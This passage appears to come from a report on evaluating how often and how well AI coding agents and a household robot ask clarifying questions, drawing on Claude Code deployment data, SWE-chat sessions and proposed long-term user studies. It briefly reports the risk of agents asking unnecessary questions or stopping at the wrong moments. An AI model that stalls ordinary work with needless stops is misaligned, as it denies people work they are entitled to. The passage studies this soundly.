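Participants should do work of their own and have a stake in the answers. Before the study, they could arrange a cupboard the way they like it, and researchers could photograph it. Later, they would have to find things where the robot put them. The photograph also provides the right answers, so researchers can measure the accuracy of participants' answers. A few minutes without questions at the start and end of each day would show the usual gap between a participant's actions, which is needed to calculate how long they take to return to the primary task. The questionnaire could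 use items from Zhou and colleagues' survey on the number of questions, the effort of answering and willingness to use the agent again.

### Records from deployment

Anthropic's February 2026 analysis of Claude Code shows what a company can learn from ordinary use. In 500,000 interactive sessions, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic also had Claude sort the reasons for stopping in a sample of 500,000 turns:

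| Why Claude stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between proposed approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify vague or incomplete requests | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

About half of these stops concerned what the person wanted, and in a third Claude asked for something it couldn't get by itself. The counts don't measure the quality of the questions. Anthropic warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that product features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude proposes a plan before it starts, may affect the figures. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* is less cautious and presents the doubling as a sign of what Anthropic's training achieved. It also says the field has no rigorous standard way to compare how reliably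 agents flag their uncertainty.

The content of an assistant's questions can matter as well as their number. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) studied one programming project in which the coding agent asked the developer 35 structured questions, 24 of which included an option to accept the current state or stop. A count alone would not distinguish these from requests for guidance.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish them. Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, and users interrupted it in 3.5–5.2%, whereas Anthropic had earlier found more questions than interruptions. The developers in *SWE-chat* are early adopters who work in public, and the two analyses may count questions differently, so neither rate is a reliable estimate for another product.

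Baumann and colleagues also found that users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. Some of these messages followed harmful guesses that a question would have prevented, while others came from people who realized what they wanted only after seeing the wrong result. Telling these cases apart requires hindsight, so a test could build on the method in *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which uses a language model to list everything the person asked for during a session and then reread the session for obstacles to fulfilling those requests. A designer could also check whether the person already knew the missing fact when the agent guessed.

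Records leave out people who gave up before there was anything to record. The sessions in *SWE-chat* had an average success rating of 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if 10% of all sessions were abandoned, never recorded and worth zero, the true average would be 65.9. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions and counted one as abandoned if it ran into trouble, failed and produced no code. This happened in 19% of troubled sessions with apparent novices and 5–7% of the others. People who abandon a task may still return to the assistant, but the sample averaged fewer than two sessions per person, so it provides little evidence about who came back.

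### What takes weeks to appear

To find out whether questions drive people away, a designer has to randomly assign people to versions that ask more or fewer questions, then follow them for months. Each person should keep the same version throughout, because being pestered by one version would affect how they react to the next.

Suppose 100 people get a robot that loses 5% of its remaining users every week, and another 100 get one that loses 2%. After a week, 5 people have stopped using the first and 2 the second, a difference that could easily be chance. After 12 weeks, 46 have stopped using the first and 22 the second.

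A long study can also show whether annoyance fades as the robot becomes familiar or builds up as it repeats itself. It can show whether people's answers get more careless, which an occasional question with a known answer would help measure. It can also show whether the robot asks less as it learns, and whether an owner who comes to trust it stops checking the cupboards. The first two weeks are worth analyzing separately, since novelty probably made people quicker to help CoBot.

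The calculations should include everyone who started the test. If the ten most annoyed owners switch the robot off in week three, the average annoyance falls and the robot seems to have improved. The designer should ask those ten why they stopped, because the reason may have been the questions or something unrelated, such as the robot breaking a bowl.
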